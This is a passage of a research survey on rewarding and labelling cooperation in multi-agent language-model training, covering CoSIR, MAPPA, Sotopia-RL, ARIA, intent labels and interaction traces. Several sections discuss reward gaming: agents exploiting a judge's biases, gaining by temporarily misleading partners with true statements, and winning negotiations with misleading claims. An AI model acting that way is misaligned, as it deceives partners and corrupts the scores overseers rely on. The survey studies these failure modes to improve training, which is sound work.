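A message's value is how much it reduces team surprisal. In the example from Chen, Lin and colleagues, only agent 1 knows that option A has a good safety rating. When agent 1 shares this, the probability that agents 2 and 3 should assign to the correct option rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1 for each of them, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. If agent 3 had already known the rating, the message would have been worth 1 bit.

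### Rewards for sharing, asking and using

A raw reduction in surprisal would also reward an agent for inventing a rating that happened to point to the right option. CoSIR therefore pays only for true ratings that the speaker has seen or heard. It also multiplies the value by 0.7, because each listener has a 30% chance of missing an ordinary message, and charges 0.01 for every rating stated. These are the scores for several statements to two listeners:

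| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| A true rating that the speaker knows, worth one bit to each listener | 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39 |
| The same rating again, after both listeners have heard it | −0.01 |
| A true rating that makes the correct option look worse for the moment | −0.01 |
| A false rating that the speaker heard from a teammate and repeats faithfully | −0.01 |
| An invented rating that happens to help both listeners | −0.01 − 0.04 = −0.05 |
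| An invented rating that costs each listener one bit | 0.7 × (−2) − 0.05 = −1.45 |

An agent also earns a reward for asking a useful question. The program calculates how much the answer would reduce team surprisal, assuming the teammate answers truthfully. If agent 2 asks for option A's safety rating before agent 1 has mentioned it, the request earns two bits, the maximum. The reward is lower if the asker has already heard a rating for that entry, or if the discussion may end before the teammate can reply. An agent loses 0.10 for asking for something it already has or that nobody knows. An agent that could answer a request also loses 0.10 on each of its turns that it leaves the request waiting.

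The score for a request doesn't depend on whether the partner answers. This is fair to an agent whose partner stays silent, but it also means the agent cannot learn from this score which partners are worth asking.

Finally, each agent is scored on its private answer. The score is the probability that its chosen option is right, given what it has seen and heard, plus the fraction of its totals that it added up correctly. A wrong choice can therefore score well if the available evidence supported it, so an agent isn't penalized for information its teammates withheld.

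Training uses self-play. At each turn the model writes 16 possible messages, the program scores all of them, and one chosen at random continues the conversation. The algorithm applies each score to the part of the message that earned it, so the model can learn from a single message to repeat a useful fact and avoid an invented claim.

### What clipping gives up

True ratings never lose points for raising surprisal, because CoSIR replaces a negative value with zero. Without this clipping, the rewards for one listener would add up to the surprisal at the start minus the surprisal at the end, whatever happened in between. Clipping makes the total depend on the order of the conversation. Suppose that the correct option has one poor rating and several good ones, and that the listener will eventually hear them all. Leaving out the delivery factor and the charge for each statement, the rewards are:

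| Order | Probability of the correct option | Rewards without clipping | Rewards with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rating first | 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Good ratings first | 1/4, then 0.71, then 1/2 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

The listener ends up knowing the same things in both conversations, but the clipped rewards favour the first. An agent that planned ahead could earn more by temporarily misleading its partner with true statements. The clipped rewards are no longer potential-based, and they also fail the ordering condition in *ARMS* because they rank one of two equally successful conversations above the other.

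The full shaping guarantee would not apply to CoSIR even without clipping, though. CoSIR trains on these scores in place of a final team reward, so there is no original reward whose best policy it could preserve. Its unclipped total would also favour conversations that leave the team better informed, whereas shaping adds the same total for every policy. Clipping only removes the protection against detours.

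Clipping the reward is probably a good tradeoff here. CoSIR credits each statement only with its immediate effect, so the training does not directly teach an agent to lower its partner's confidence now to earn a larger reward later. For the same reason, an unclipped reward would punish an agent for honestly reporting a poor rating of the correct option, even if the report later proved useful. The risk of an agent learning to lower its partner's confidence first would grow if a developer kept the clipping but switched to an algorithm that adds up rewards over the whole conversation.

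### Training on information and training on results

Chen, Lin and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on seven tasks that they had not seen in training. These included solving puzzles with divided clues, combining facts from separate documents, and counting words in a list that the agents had split between them. For comparison, a version that they call Outcome-RL trained in the same environment with a reward only for the final team result. The table shows the gain over the untrained model in the sum of the seven scores, which has a maximum of 700:

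| Model | Untrained total | Gain with outcome reward | Gain with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.60 | 11.12 | 31.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.17 | 1.74 | 24.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.02 | 3.06 | 27.92 |

CoSIR raised average scores on all seven tasks with all three models, by about four points per task. Some of these gains are well within the variation between runs. For example, Qwen3-4B improved by only 0.36 points at combining facts from documents, where its score varied by about five points. The totals are better evidence because they show the same pattern in all three models.

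CoSIR scores information instead of results, but it also gets more feedback than Outcome-RL. It scores 16 candidate messages at every turn, while Outcome-RL applies the final result to the one conversation that took place. Some of CoSIR's advantage may come from this extra feedback. A trainer could test this by finishing the discussion from each candidate message, as C3 does, and rewarding only the final result.

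The models did share more after training. In HiddenBench, where each agent holds private facts, agents built on Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3% of those facts, up from 68.5%. In one case, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two agents never mentioned what they knew, and the team chose a building that had lost half its roof. After training, the agents shared both facts in the first round, and all four chose correctly.

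Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged that agents withheld information in 18.7% of conversations after training, compared with 18.5% before. These figures combine all three models and three of the tasks. They could miss an increase in disclosure, because the judge may still mark a conversation in which an agent shares three facts instead of two but keeps back a fourth. The judge may also have made mistakes. It did find that agents ignored a teammate's input less often (22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%) and went ahead without a needed clarification less often (32.0%, down from 36.4%).

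CoSIR seems to have made agents share information more often, but not reliably. The method also needs a task in which the trainer knows every fact, who holds it, and which answer is correct. That is easy to arrange with a table of ratings but much harder in a software project, where nobody can list in advance what a colleague will need to know. Chen, Lin and colleagues rely on habits learned in the artificial task carrying over to real ones.

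### Asking a judge to score each action

A judge can score steps whose value nobody can calculate. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) uses a large language model as a "coach" for smaller ones. Its method, MAPPA, shows the coach an agent's role, input and action, along with any output or error messages from the software the agent ran. The coach then scores the action from 0 to 10. It can do this without being given the right answer, although in this paper it also received information on how the final answer or prediction compared with the truth.

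In one experiment, a data engineer prepares files, a modeller trains a statistical model on them, and an analyst uses that model to make predictions. If the analyst's program stops because a file is missing, the coach has instructions to check which agent should have saved it and to blame that agent. The instructions aren't entirely consistent, because they also recommend a score of 2 or 3 when code crashes because of an earlier agent's failure, which would punish an analyst that had done nothing wrong.

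Li and colleagues trained three-agent teams on mathematics problems and on this kind of data analysis. With Qwen3-4B as the underlying model, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 49.2% to 66.7%. On six data analysis tasks held back from training, the share of successful runs rose from 50.0% (12 of 24) to 66.7% (16 of 24). Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues report the best point in that run, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. The main results compare trained teams with untrained ones, so they don't show whether the coach was better than a reward for the final result.

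The coach also had an unintended preference, giving higher scores on regression tasks, where the team predicts a quantity, than on classification tasks, where it predicts a category. For the data engineer, the gap grew from 1.15 points at the start to 1.67 at the end. With further training, success at classification fell back to its starting level of 43.8%, while regression stayed at its peak of 87.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the preference. An agent can't choose its task, but MAPPA compares scores across all tasks together, so training could reinforce even mediocre regression work because its score was above average. The regression work may also have deserved higher scores. The evidence is thin, since the classification results rest on 16 runs.

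Judges can also reward the wrong things. Li and colleagues mention that language models are known to favor longer answers and answers that resemble their own. In an example from training, the coach gave 0.8 out of 1 to an agent that had the right idea for a geometry problem but abandoned it and got stuck. The coach praised the agent for testing and correcting its assumptions. That may be a good habit to encourage, but a difference reward would have credited this attempt only if it had helped the next agent reach the answer.

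MAPPA might also teach an agent to take more steps than it needs. An action's total includes the scores of later actions, and no score is below zero, so extra steps can never lower the total. Potential-based shaping avoids this kind of exploitation.

### Scoring single utterances with hindsight

In conversation, the value of a remark often depends on the reply. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, therefore have the judge wait until the conversation is over. They use Sotopia, a set of role-played social situations in which two agents with private goals persuade, negotiate or work together. The procedure has four steps:

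1. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rates how well an agent achieved its goal in the whole conversation.
2. It then reads the full conversation again and gives each of the agent's utterances a share between 0 and 1. An utterance with a share of 0.5 in a conversation rated 9 scores 4.5. Utterances receive similar scores for maintaining the relationship and for seeking knowledge.
3. A smaller model learns to predict the combined score from the conversation up to that utterance.
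4. The agent trains on those predictions, which are available before the partner has replied.

The trained agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goals in the hardest situations when its partner was GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself scored 6.97 in the same position. Other comparisons used a weaker partner:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o's conversations only | 6.76 |
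| Every utterance gets the whole conversation's score | 5.61 |
| Each utterance gets its own share of the goal score | 7.21 |
| Shares for goal, relationship and knowledge combined | 7.81 |
| Combined shares, but judged without seeing what came next | 6.69 |

Giving every utterance the same score left the agent worse than imitation alone. Hindsight mattered too, since the same judge produced no improvement when it saw only the conversation so far. (A trainer can also simulate the next few turns, to get some hindsight while the conversation is still going on.)

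Human raters gave the final agent 5.89, while GPT-4o gave it 7.81. Adding the scores for relationship and knowledge raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent did not merely learn its judge's preferences, because its scores also improved with five different partners and five different model judges. This rules out a quirk of one model, but language models could still share a bias. The human ratings are the better check, and they suggest that much of the last improvement raised scores from models without making the agent better in people's judgment.

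The score also measures success from only one agent's side. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help an agent win a negotiation, and a judge that divides credit for reaching the agent's goal may reward that claim. The relationship score may partly counteract this. For joint work, it would be safer to start from a result that includes the partner's goal.

### Pooling rewards over similar intentions

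*ARIA* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) avoids a judge by averaging rewards across similar utterances. An agent can phrase the same offer in thousands of ways, so most sentences occur only once in training, and their reward depends on a single game that may have been decided by luck. ARIA converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups sentences whose numbers are close. It then takes the final reward of each game, discounts it for earlier steps, and averages it over utterances from the same group that followed similar conversations. Ignoring the discount, if three agents offer to concede first in different words and two of them win, each offer receives 2/3 instead of 1, 1 and 0.

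Yang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B agent for three rounds, and its win rate rose from 29.3% to 58.0% in bargaining and from 38.3% to 48.8% in negotiation. Across four games, they report an average advantage of 9.95% over other training methods. Two of the games have a single player who asks questions, and the other two reward an agent for doing better than its opponent, so none of them tests cooperation.

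Yang and colleagues call the groups "intentions", but they group utterances by meaning, regardless of what the speakers go on to do. One cook may say "I'll bring the onions" and bring them, while another says it and forgets. ARIA could put both promises in the same group and give them the same reward. The proof that pooling introduces little error assumes that all the utterances in a group have nearly the same consequences, which isn't true of kept and broken promises. The groups can also be chosen badly. Dividing the whole of negotiation into only two groups scored best on standard measures of quality, so Yang and colleagues instead keep dividing the groups until further division hardly changes the rewards.

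### Choosing what to score

A trainer who can replay the task can measure a step's effect directly, and one who knows all the relevant facts can calculate a message's value. A judge is the most widely applicable of the three methods, but its errors are the hardest to notice from the training scores alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that replaying takes more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows. C3 was the only method in the survey's collection that scored messages by replaying.

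| What the trainer scores | Cost | What the trainer needs to know | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the team (difference reward, C3) | Extra runs for every step scored | The final result, and everything needed to restart from that step | Differences between actions disappear in noise, or a partner that isn't ready makes a good first attempt look bad | Repeated runs rank the same actions differently, or a handover scores well only with a better partner |
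| Value to the hearers (CoSIR) | Designing a suitable task, after which scoring is cheap | Every relevant fact, who holds it, and the correct answer | Agents learn to share in the training task but not reliably elsewhere, or choose an order that earns more | Scores rise in training while withholding continues in new tasks, or equally informed teams earn different totals |
| A judge's opinion (MAPPA, Sotopia-RL) | One or more model calls for each step or conversation, plus human checks | What the agent saw and did, and preferably what happened next | Agents learn what the judge likes, including its biases | The judge's scores rise faster than human ratings or task results, or one kind of task improves while another declines |

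## Labelling what agents were trying to do

An intent label can distinguish a cook who puts an onion on the counter for its partner from one who only wants to free its hands. Trainers have to decide what each label describes, who or what supplies it, and whether it is supplied during the task or afterwards.

### What a label describes

A labeller can record an agent's subgoal (such as putting an onion in the left pot), its plan for both agents (such as "I fetch the onions and you cook"), or its stance towards its partner (such as helping, ignoring or competing). The cook at the counter has the same subgoal whatever its reason for putting the onion there, so a subgoal label cannot separate the two explanations. Plan or stance labels can separate them, but the labeller usually has to watch for longer to identify a plan or stance.

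Researchers mostly label subgoals. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents to infer their partners' subgoals in Overcooked from a list of 44, most of them tied to a particular pot, pile or counter. They also tried shorter lists of 11 and 6, and a version that predicted only the partner's next basic action, such as a step to the left. The longest list worked best and the basic actions worst, but average team results were similar with all four. In this game, at least, a trainer would lose little by choosing a label that takes less work to produce.

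Labels of stance are rarer. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Multi-Agent Trajectories Using Programmatic Weak Supervision*, used one in a simulated flock, where "friendly" animals gather together and "unfriendly" ones stay apart. The distance between the animals shows their stance. Stance is harder to see in a narrow kitchen, where a cook may help most by keeping out of the way.

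### Asking the person who acts

Researchers can ask people what they were trying to do, but asking during the task is distracting, and people asked afterwards may have forgotten a plan they dropped. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) asked both during and after the task. They were building a software coach that watches a team at work and steps in when its members seem to be following different plans. To learn how people behave in such teams, they had 40 participants play four rounds of each of two computer games with a simulated robot.

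In one game, Movers, the pair carries three boxes to a truck. Each box takes two to lift, so the players have to choose the same one. In the other, Flood, a police car and a fire engine rescue people from several sites, some of which need both vehicles. Players see only part of the scene and cannot send messages. The intention that Seo and colleagues wanted to label was the box or site that the player was heading for. They collected it as follows:

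1. The participant clicks on a destination, and clicks again whenever the plan changes.
2. If five time steps pass without a report, the software asks for one.
3. The software allows the participant to pick up, drop or rescue only at the chosen destination, so a forgotten update comes to light when the participant tries to act.
4. After each round, the participant watches a replay that shows the actions and reported destinations together, and corrects any that are wrong.

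The procedure may also change what it measures. A player who has just clicked on a box and sees a red circle flashing around it may be slower to abandon it than a player who was not asked to click.

Labelling takes a lot of work, so Seo and colleagues used only 30% of the labels for training, along with the full record of movements, and kept the rest for checking. They trained a model of how a person with a given intention acts and how intentions change. To test it, they gave the model an intention, ran it 1,000 times, and counted how often it finished the intended job within 20 steps. It did so in 79% of runs in Movers and 58% in Flood. When it failed, it usually finished no job at all rather than a different one.

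The model reached the truck in 99.6% of runs but the three boxes in only 69% to 75%. Seo and colleagues explain that a player carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck, while a player with empty hands could be heading for any box. The model therefore did best on the goal that an observer could usually guess without a label.

In a second study, 30 people played with the coach and 30 without. During play the coach had no labels. It inferred each player's intention from their movements and estimated how much better the team would do if both players followed the best shared plan. If the gain was large enough to justify an interruption, it paused the game and recommended that plan. The average scores, after a deduction for the interruptions, were:

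| Game | Without the coach | With the coach | Interruptions per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 78.6 | 90.8 | 3.9 |
| Flood | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. However, the coach could see the whole scene while the players saw only part of it, and the other group received no advice, so some of the benefit may have come from the coach's better view. The study doesn't show how much depended on the labels. A fairer comparison would include a coach that sees everything but has learned nothing about intentions.

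A trainer can put the same question to an artificial agent, but the reason it gives may not be what produced the action.

### Labels from what happened next

It is much cheaper to let a program read the intention off the record afterwards. Ni and colleagues label each moment with the next thing the agent uses. If a cook leaves the onion pile at step 30 and drops the onion in a pot at step 36, every step in between gets the label "onion in pot". In their notation,

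cₜ = I at time t(next)

where cₜ is the label at step t, I records which object the agent is using and how, and t(next) is the first step from t onwards at which it uses anything. The last steps of an episode get no intention if nothing follows.

Ni and colleagues state that this rule assumes agents don't change their minds partway through and are skilled enough to do what they intend. The first assumption is a problem for studying cooperation. Suppose a cook carries an onion towards the pot for four steps, sees that its partner has run out, turns round, and puts the onion on the counter at step nine. The rule labels all nine steps "onion on counter", as if the cook had meant to share from the start, so the labels don't show when it adjusted to its partner. The labels also omit failed attempts to help. If the partner's path is blocked and the cook gives up on the handover, the label describes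 whatever the cook did next.

These problems probably mattered little in Ni and colleagues' experiment, because the partners were all trained agents with settled habits. People change their minds more often. The researchers trained ten partners, grouped those that worked well with one another's teammates, and trained a specialist to work with each group. Networks trained on the hindsight labels then predicted a new partner's next subgoal, and the agent used the predictions to choose a specialist. This agent matched or beat a single agent trained with all ten partners in six of seven kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. It did worse without the prediction step.

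Zhan and colleagues had earlier labelled intentions by rule. They divided half of a basketball court into 90 boxes and took each player's intention to be the next box in which he stands still. This produced labels for more than 100,000 recorded passages of play without human effort. They trained a model to choose destinations for the five attackers and then move each player based on all five destinations. Professional analysts compared its animations with those of two models trained without these labels. The analysts found it more realistic in all 25 comparisons with a model that treated the team as a single unit. Against a model with a separate part for each player, they preferred it in 15 comparisons, preferred the other in 6 and saw no difference in 4. The recordings left out the defenders, so the rule could not distinguish a player who had reached his chosen spot from one whom a defender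 had stopped.

Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) relied less on the next completed action in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*. They used 75 recordings of people searching a damaged building for victims in the game Minecraft. They ran a path-finding program to work out how someone would move towards many possible doors and victims, then trained a network to predict the likely destination from a movement. They labelled each moment by combining the network's estimate with the place the person reached next, where the record showed one. If a person sets off for one room and ends in another, the label can therefore reflect both.

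### Intentions that nobody labelled

An algorithm can also treat the intention as a missing quantity and fill it in. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, did this for imitation, where an agent learns by copying recorded experts. Copying goes wrong when experts in the same position do opposite things. If one walks left to a red block and another walks right to a green one, an agent that ignores intentions has no way to decide between them. Their algorithm starts with a rough model and repeats three steps:

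1. Find the sequence of intentions that best explains each recording under the current model.
2. Adjust the policy so that it acts as the experts did when they had those intentions.
3. Adjust the model of when one intention gives way to another.

In the landmark tasks below, an artificial expert visits every landmark in any order. The Movers recordings come from people. Higher scores are better. The last column gives the share of time steps at which the version with some labels identified the intention correctly.

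| Task | Expert | Imitation that ignores intentions | No labels | Labels for 20% of recordings | Intentions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 93% |
| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −8.7 | 13.6 | 24.6 | – |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 | 83% |
| Movers | −67.6 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 | 60% |

A few labels helped most where there were many landmarks to choose from. In Movers, neither the labels nor modelling intentions at all made a difference to the score. The agent there performed about as well as the people it copied, even though it misjudged their intention 40% of the time (a random guess would be wrong about 80% of the time). The signalling game with red and green states also produced a good score despite a misunderstanding.

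Seo and Unhelkar also note that different models of intention can produce exactly the same behaviour. The algorithm may divide the recordings into sensible groups without any way to tell which group means "red block", and they used some labels when measuring accuracy to make that connection. Their method also needs to know the number of possible intentions in advance. (Records without labels have other uses in training, which depend less on naming intentions.)

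Inference can also take place while the partner is still acting. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) give the agent a list of subtasks and have it estimate which one the person is doing. After each move, and until someone finishes a subtask, it updates:

new belief in a subtask ∝ old belief × chance of that move if the person were doing that subtask

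The chance comes from assuming that the person usually takes the best action and otherwise picks one at random. Suppose two subtasks, cooking and serving, seem equally likely, and the person has five possible actions. The person takes the best action 68% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time. If the person takes an action that is best for cooking but not for serving, the agent's belief that they are cooking rises from 50% to 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.08), or about 89%. A second such action raises it to about 99%, so the agent can start serving.

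Lin and colleagues model the person as if acting alone, with the agent in a supporting role. The modelled person therefore never switches subtasks to help the agent. If a real partner does, the agent can detect the new subtask, but its model cannot represent the reason for the switch.

### Three uses of a label

A trainer can use an intention in three ways. As an *input*, it tells a policy what to pursue or what the partner is pursuing. As a *prediction target*, it teaches an agent to work out what its partner is trying to do. As a *reward*, it pays the agent for having a particular intention of its own. Only the reward is aimed directly at making the agent intend to cooperate, and the systems described here hardly use it:

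| System | What the intention describes | Where it comes from | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Next box or site | The participant, during play and in review | Input to a model of people, which a coach then uses to predict |
| Ni and colleagues | Next object used | A rule, afterwards | Prediction target |
| Zhan and colleagues | Next resting place on the court | A rule, afterwards | Input |
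| Oguntola and colleagues | Next door or victim | A model and the later record | Prediction target |
| Seo and Unhelkar | Next landmark or box | An algorithm, with or without some labels | Input |
| Lin and colleagues | Partner's current subtask | A model, during play | Input |
| Liu and colleagues | A change in the team's surroundings | The agents' own training | Input, with a bonus for acting on it |

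An input can make an agent act as if it had an intention without giving it one that lasts. In the basketball model, for example, changing the destinations changes where the players go. If an agent helps whenever its input is "helpful", whoever sets the input decides whether the agent stays committed to helping.

An agent can also recognise an intention to cooperate without having one. An agent that predicts its partner is coming for the last onion can leave the onion there or take it first. The prediction is equally accurate in both cases, so training on predictions doesn't favour either. Oguntola and colleagues say that their purpose is not to train an agent to perform a task. In Ni and colleagues' system, a shared outcome reward trained the specialists to work well with their partners, and the predictions only help to choose among the specialists.

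The nearest approach to the third use is *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to act on a shared code. At each step, the agent that can see the most others acts as commander and picks one of 16 codes, which at first mean nothing. Every agent in its view receives the code and acts on it. As well as the task reward, training favours behaviour that makes the code recognisable from what happens next:

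I = H(z | o) − H(z | o, o′)

Here z is the code, o is what the commander sees now, o′ is what it sees one step later, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose there are two equally likely codes. If the agents always attack under one and always move under the other, the next observation reveals the code, so I is one bit. If they do the same thing under both, I is zero.

Shared codes help with the problem in the climbing game, where each agent avoids the best action because it cannot rely on the other. In a hunting task that penalizes an agent for attacking alone, agents trained with rival methods learned never to attack. Agents with codes learned to attack together, and they outperformed the rivals in all six tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. During training, the agents also began to keep the same code for longer, which looks a little like commitment. When Liu and colleagues took the codes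 away from trained agents, performance fell to 0% of its normal level in three tasks and 56% in a fourth. The agents clearly relied on the codes, although most networks would do worse without an input they had always had.

However, the extra term rewards agents for recognisably following a code, not for wanting to help. A code for "everyone retreat" earns them as much as one for "everyone attack". The task reward determines which codes are worth choosing. The method also requires teammates that receive the code and have trained to follow it, which excludes most human partners.

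To reward cooperative intention itself, a trainer would need labels of why an agent did something for its partner. Among these systems' labels, only those marking animals as friendly or unfriendly describe a stance. Most of the labels name a place or an object, which a program can check against where the person ends up. No such check exists for a motive, so mistakes in motive labels are more likely and harder to find.

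### What wrong labels do to a reward

Suppose that an agent means to help its partner in 20% of its actions, and that a labeller recognises both helpful and other actions correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 actions, the labels would be:

| | Labelled helpful | Labelled not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to help | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not meant to help | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

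Of the 260 actions labelled helpful, 80 (about 31%) were not meant to help. The share is this high because there were four times as many actions not meant to help as actions that were. If the agent meant to help in only 5% of its actions, as it might early in training, 68% of the "helpful" labels would be wrong.

The harm from these labelling errors depends on how the labels are used. If another agent learns by imitating the actions labelled helpful, nearly a third of its examples are actions that weren't meant to help. If each "helpful" label instead earns a reward of 1, an action meant to help earns 0.9 on average and any other action earns 0.1. Trying to help still earns more, but the difference is 0.8 instead of the 1 that perfect labels would give, and each reward is less reliable, so learning takes longer.

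That holds only if the errors are spread at random. Suppose that 100 of the 800 other actions are spare onions, which the cook drops near its partner to free its hands, and that all 80 mistakes concern these. The labeller is still right 90% of the time on both kinds of action, but a dropped spare now earns 0.8 on average. If the time lost on a real handover reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, the handover earns only 0.7, and training will favour dropping spares. As the agent drops more spares, a larger share of the "helpful" labels will be wrong. With 300 spares instead of 100, the same labeller would produce 240 false "helpful" labels and 180 true ones, so 57% would be wrong.

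An audit can reveal this if the auditor has better evidence than the labeller did, such as a longer recording or a repeat of the situation with the partner elsewhere. In a random sample of 100 actions labelled helpful, the auditor should find about 31 mistakes, give or take 9. Noticing that nearly all of them involve spare onions is more useful than the number itself, because the trainer can then change the labelling instructions. If the mistakes have no pattern, and a second sample gives the error rate among the other labels, the trainer can correct the reward with arithmetic:

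corrected reward = (label − 0.1) / 0.8

When the label is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, this reward averages 1 for an action meant to help and 0 for any other. It doesn't solve the problem of the spares, which would still get a reward of 0.875. One audit at the start isn't enough, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

A second labeller helps if the two make their mistakes independently. Both would then label 162 of the 200 helpful actions as helpful, and only 8 of the other 800. If the trainer rewards only actions that both label as helpful, the share of wrong "helpful" labels falls from 31% to about 5%, but 38 helpful actions go unrewarded instead of 20.

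Two labellers who watch the same short clip and follow the same instructions may make the same mistake about the spare onions. In the worst case they agree on every action and the share of wrong labels stays at 31%, whereas independent labellers with the same accuracy would disagree on 18% of actions. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that labels are right. The review in *Socratic* has a similar weakness, because the participant checks his own report. He may notice that he forgot to click, but he is unlikely to correct a mistake about his own motives. A second labeller would be more useful if they knew something the first did not. For example, one could see only the action, while the other also saw what the agent did when its partner no longer needed the onion.

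## Learning from records of interaction and from partners

An interaction trace records an action along with what led up to it and what followed, context that an intent label of a word or two leaves out. A trainer can add labels to a trace, but an agent can also learn from an unlabelled trace by imitating a participant. The agent can learn some things only with a live partner, who reacts to what it does.

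### What a trace has to hold

An agent can learn from the cook who turned back on the way to the pot and left its onion for its partner, but only if the trace includes whatever made the cook turn. That takes:

- *separate observations*, because the cook could respond only to what it saw or heard itself;
- *messages*, including unfinished and unanswered ones;
- *actions*, including waiting;
- *repairs*, in which partners notice a misunderstanding and clear it up;
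- *abandoned plans*, such as the trip to the pot;
- *times on a shared clock*, so that a trainer can tell whether the cook turned before or after its partner called.

For *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected most of this from 18 pairs of strangers. The pairs played the two-player mode of Portal 2, a video game in which players solve puzzles by shooting linked doorways onto walls and moving themselves or objects through them. The 11.5 hours of play contain about 24,500 utterances. The researchers recorded each player's screen and voice, and logged the positions of players and objects and each player's direction of view 60 times a second. Anyone with these files can replay a game exactly. The transcripts preserve false starts and unfinished sentences. For the first six levels, the researchers also noted when each pair first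 and last completed each subtask, since players often had to start again.

A session's final score would be the number of levels completed, which was 8 for the median pair. This score doesn't measure how partners dealt with misunderstandings. In one game, two players stood face to face and one told the other to go right. The second player asked whether that meant their own right, and stepped sideways to show what they meant. The first player then adopted the second player's point of view, but the second had meanwhile switched to the first player's and went the wrong way again. After one more correction, they had a convention they could both use. The exchange affected the score only by taking a few seconds.

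A text chat would also leave out which way players faced, what they pointed at and how they timed their speech. One player asked for a portal "here" while facing a wall, and others fired the portal gun at an object to point it out. Players also counted aloud together to synchronise their actions, which they couldn't have done by taking turns to type. Once a pair had found a solution, they seldom discussed the plan, so an agent that learned from their words alone would miss much of their best-coordinated play.

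Sound and video didn't help annotators agree on the purpose of what players said, though. Four annotators labelled 176 utterances by their function in the joint work, such as giving an instruction or making an offer. Their agreement was 0.58 with only the transcript and 0.56 with sound and video as well, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence left more room for interpretation. The recordings also don't show a plan that a player abandoned before mentioning it or starting to carry it out. The study didn't train an agent, so we don't know how much one would gain from sound and video.

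### Imitating moves

To imitate a participant, an agent predicts what that participant did at each step from what the participant knew at the time. Training reduces the loss

L = −[log π(a₁ | h₁) + log π(a₂ | h₂) + …]

Here hₜ is everything the participant had seen, heard and done before step t, aₜ is what it did next, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the agent gives to that action. If cooks in the same situation handed over an onion in 80 of 100 records, the loss is lowest when the agent does so with probability 0.8. The agent doesn't have to discover handovers by chance, which was the difficulty in the climbing game. But it copies mistakes as readily as good moves, so the trainer has to choose the records carefully.

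A program can generate good traces. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, did this for a puzzle in which two players sit on opposite sides of a table and sort objects into four bins. Each player can reach two of the bins and knows only some of the rules, such as that two objects belong in the same row. On each turn, a player can move an object, share a rule or ask about one. A planning program solved each practice game in five ways, and Peng and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 of its solutions, about 10,000 moves in all. They compared agents that could only share rules unasked, only ask and answer questions, do both, or do neither.

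In the strongest Llama 3.1 set-up, agents that could both share and ask solved more of the 300 new puzzles than the other agents did. Asking generally worked better than sharing unasked, because agents often shared rules that their partners didn't need. The agents also made many moves that contradicted what they already knew. Peng and colleagues added a program that checked up to four candidate moves against the rules of the game and everything the agent could work out, and chose the first valid one. This raised the success rate of a Llama 3 model that reasoned before acting from 29.7% to 70.0%, so imitation had evidently taught the model the form of a move better than how to choose one.

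Some of the silent agents succeeded in more than 81% of games. Peng and colleagues explain that these agents had memorised likely sequences of moves. Guessing also often works because there are so few bins to choose from. The silent agents made more moves that broke known rules, and the game rejected more of their placements. In a study, 30 people needed about as many steps with silent agents as with fully communicative ones, but found the silent agents more confusing.

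Pairs of agents did worse when the two had different means of communicating. This may be partly because the planner's solutions were all optimal or nearly so. Such solutions contain few misunderstandings, so an agent that imitates them gets few examples of how to repair one.

### Imitating arguments for cooperation

The record of a discussion includes the reasons people or agents gave, and an agent can learn to give such reasons too. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a "seed" agent to argue for cooperation and placed it among agents they had not trained. They call its effect on the others Alignment Propagation.

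Their game is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game lasts ten rounds, and in three of them the points are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively. In each round, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote, and the majority decides the team's move.

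Hsing and colleagues prepared the seed in three steps:

1. They simulated 10,000 games against opponents with nine different strategies, in five scenarios such as sharing vaccines. Kimi-K2, a large 2025 model, wrote ideal contributions to the team's discussion. Its prompt told it to respond to earlier speakers, consider the welfare of both teams, and keep cooperating even after exploitation.
2. They kept contributions that chose cooperation on principle, and discarded any that relied on retaliation or argued only from outcomes.
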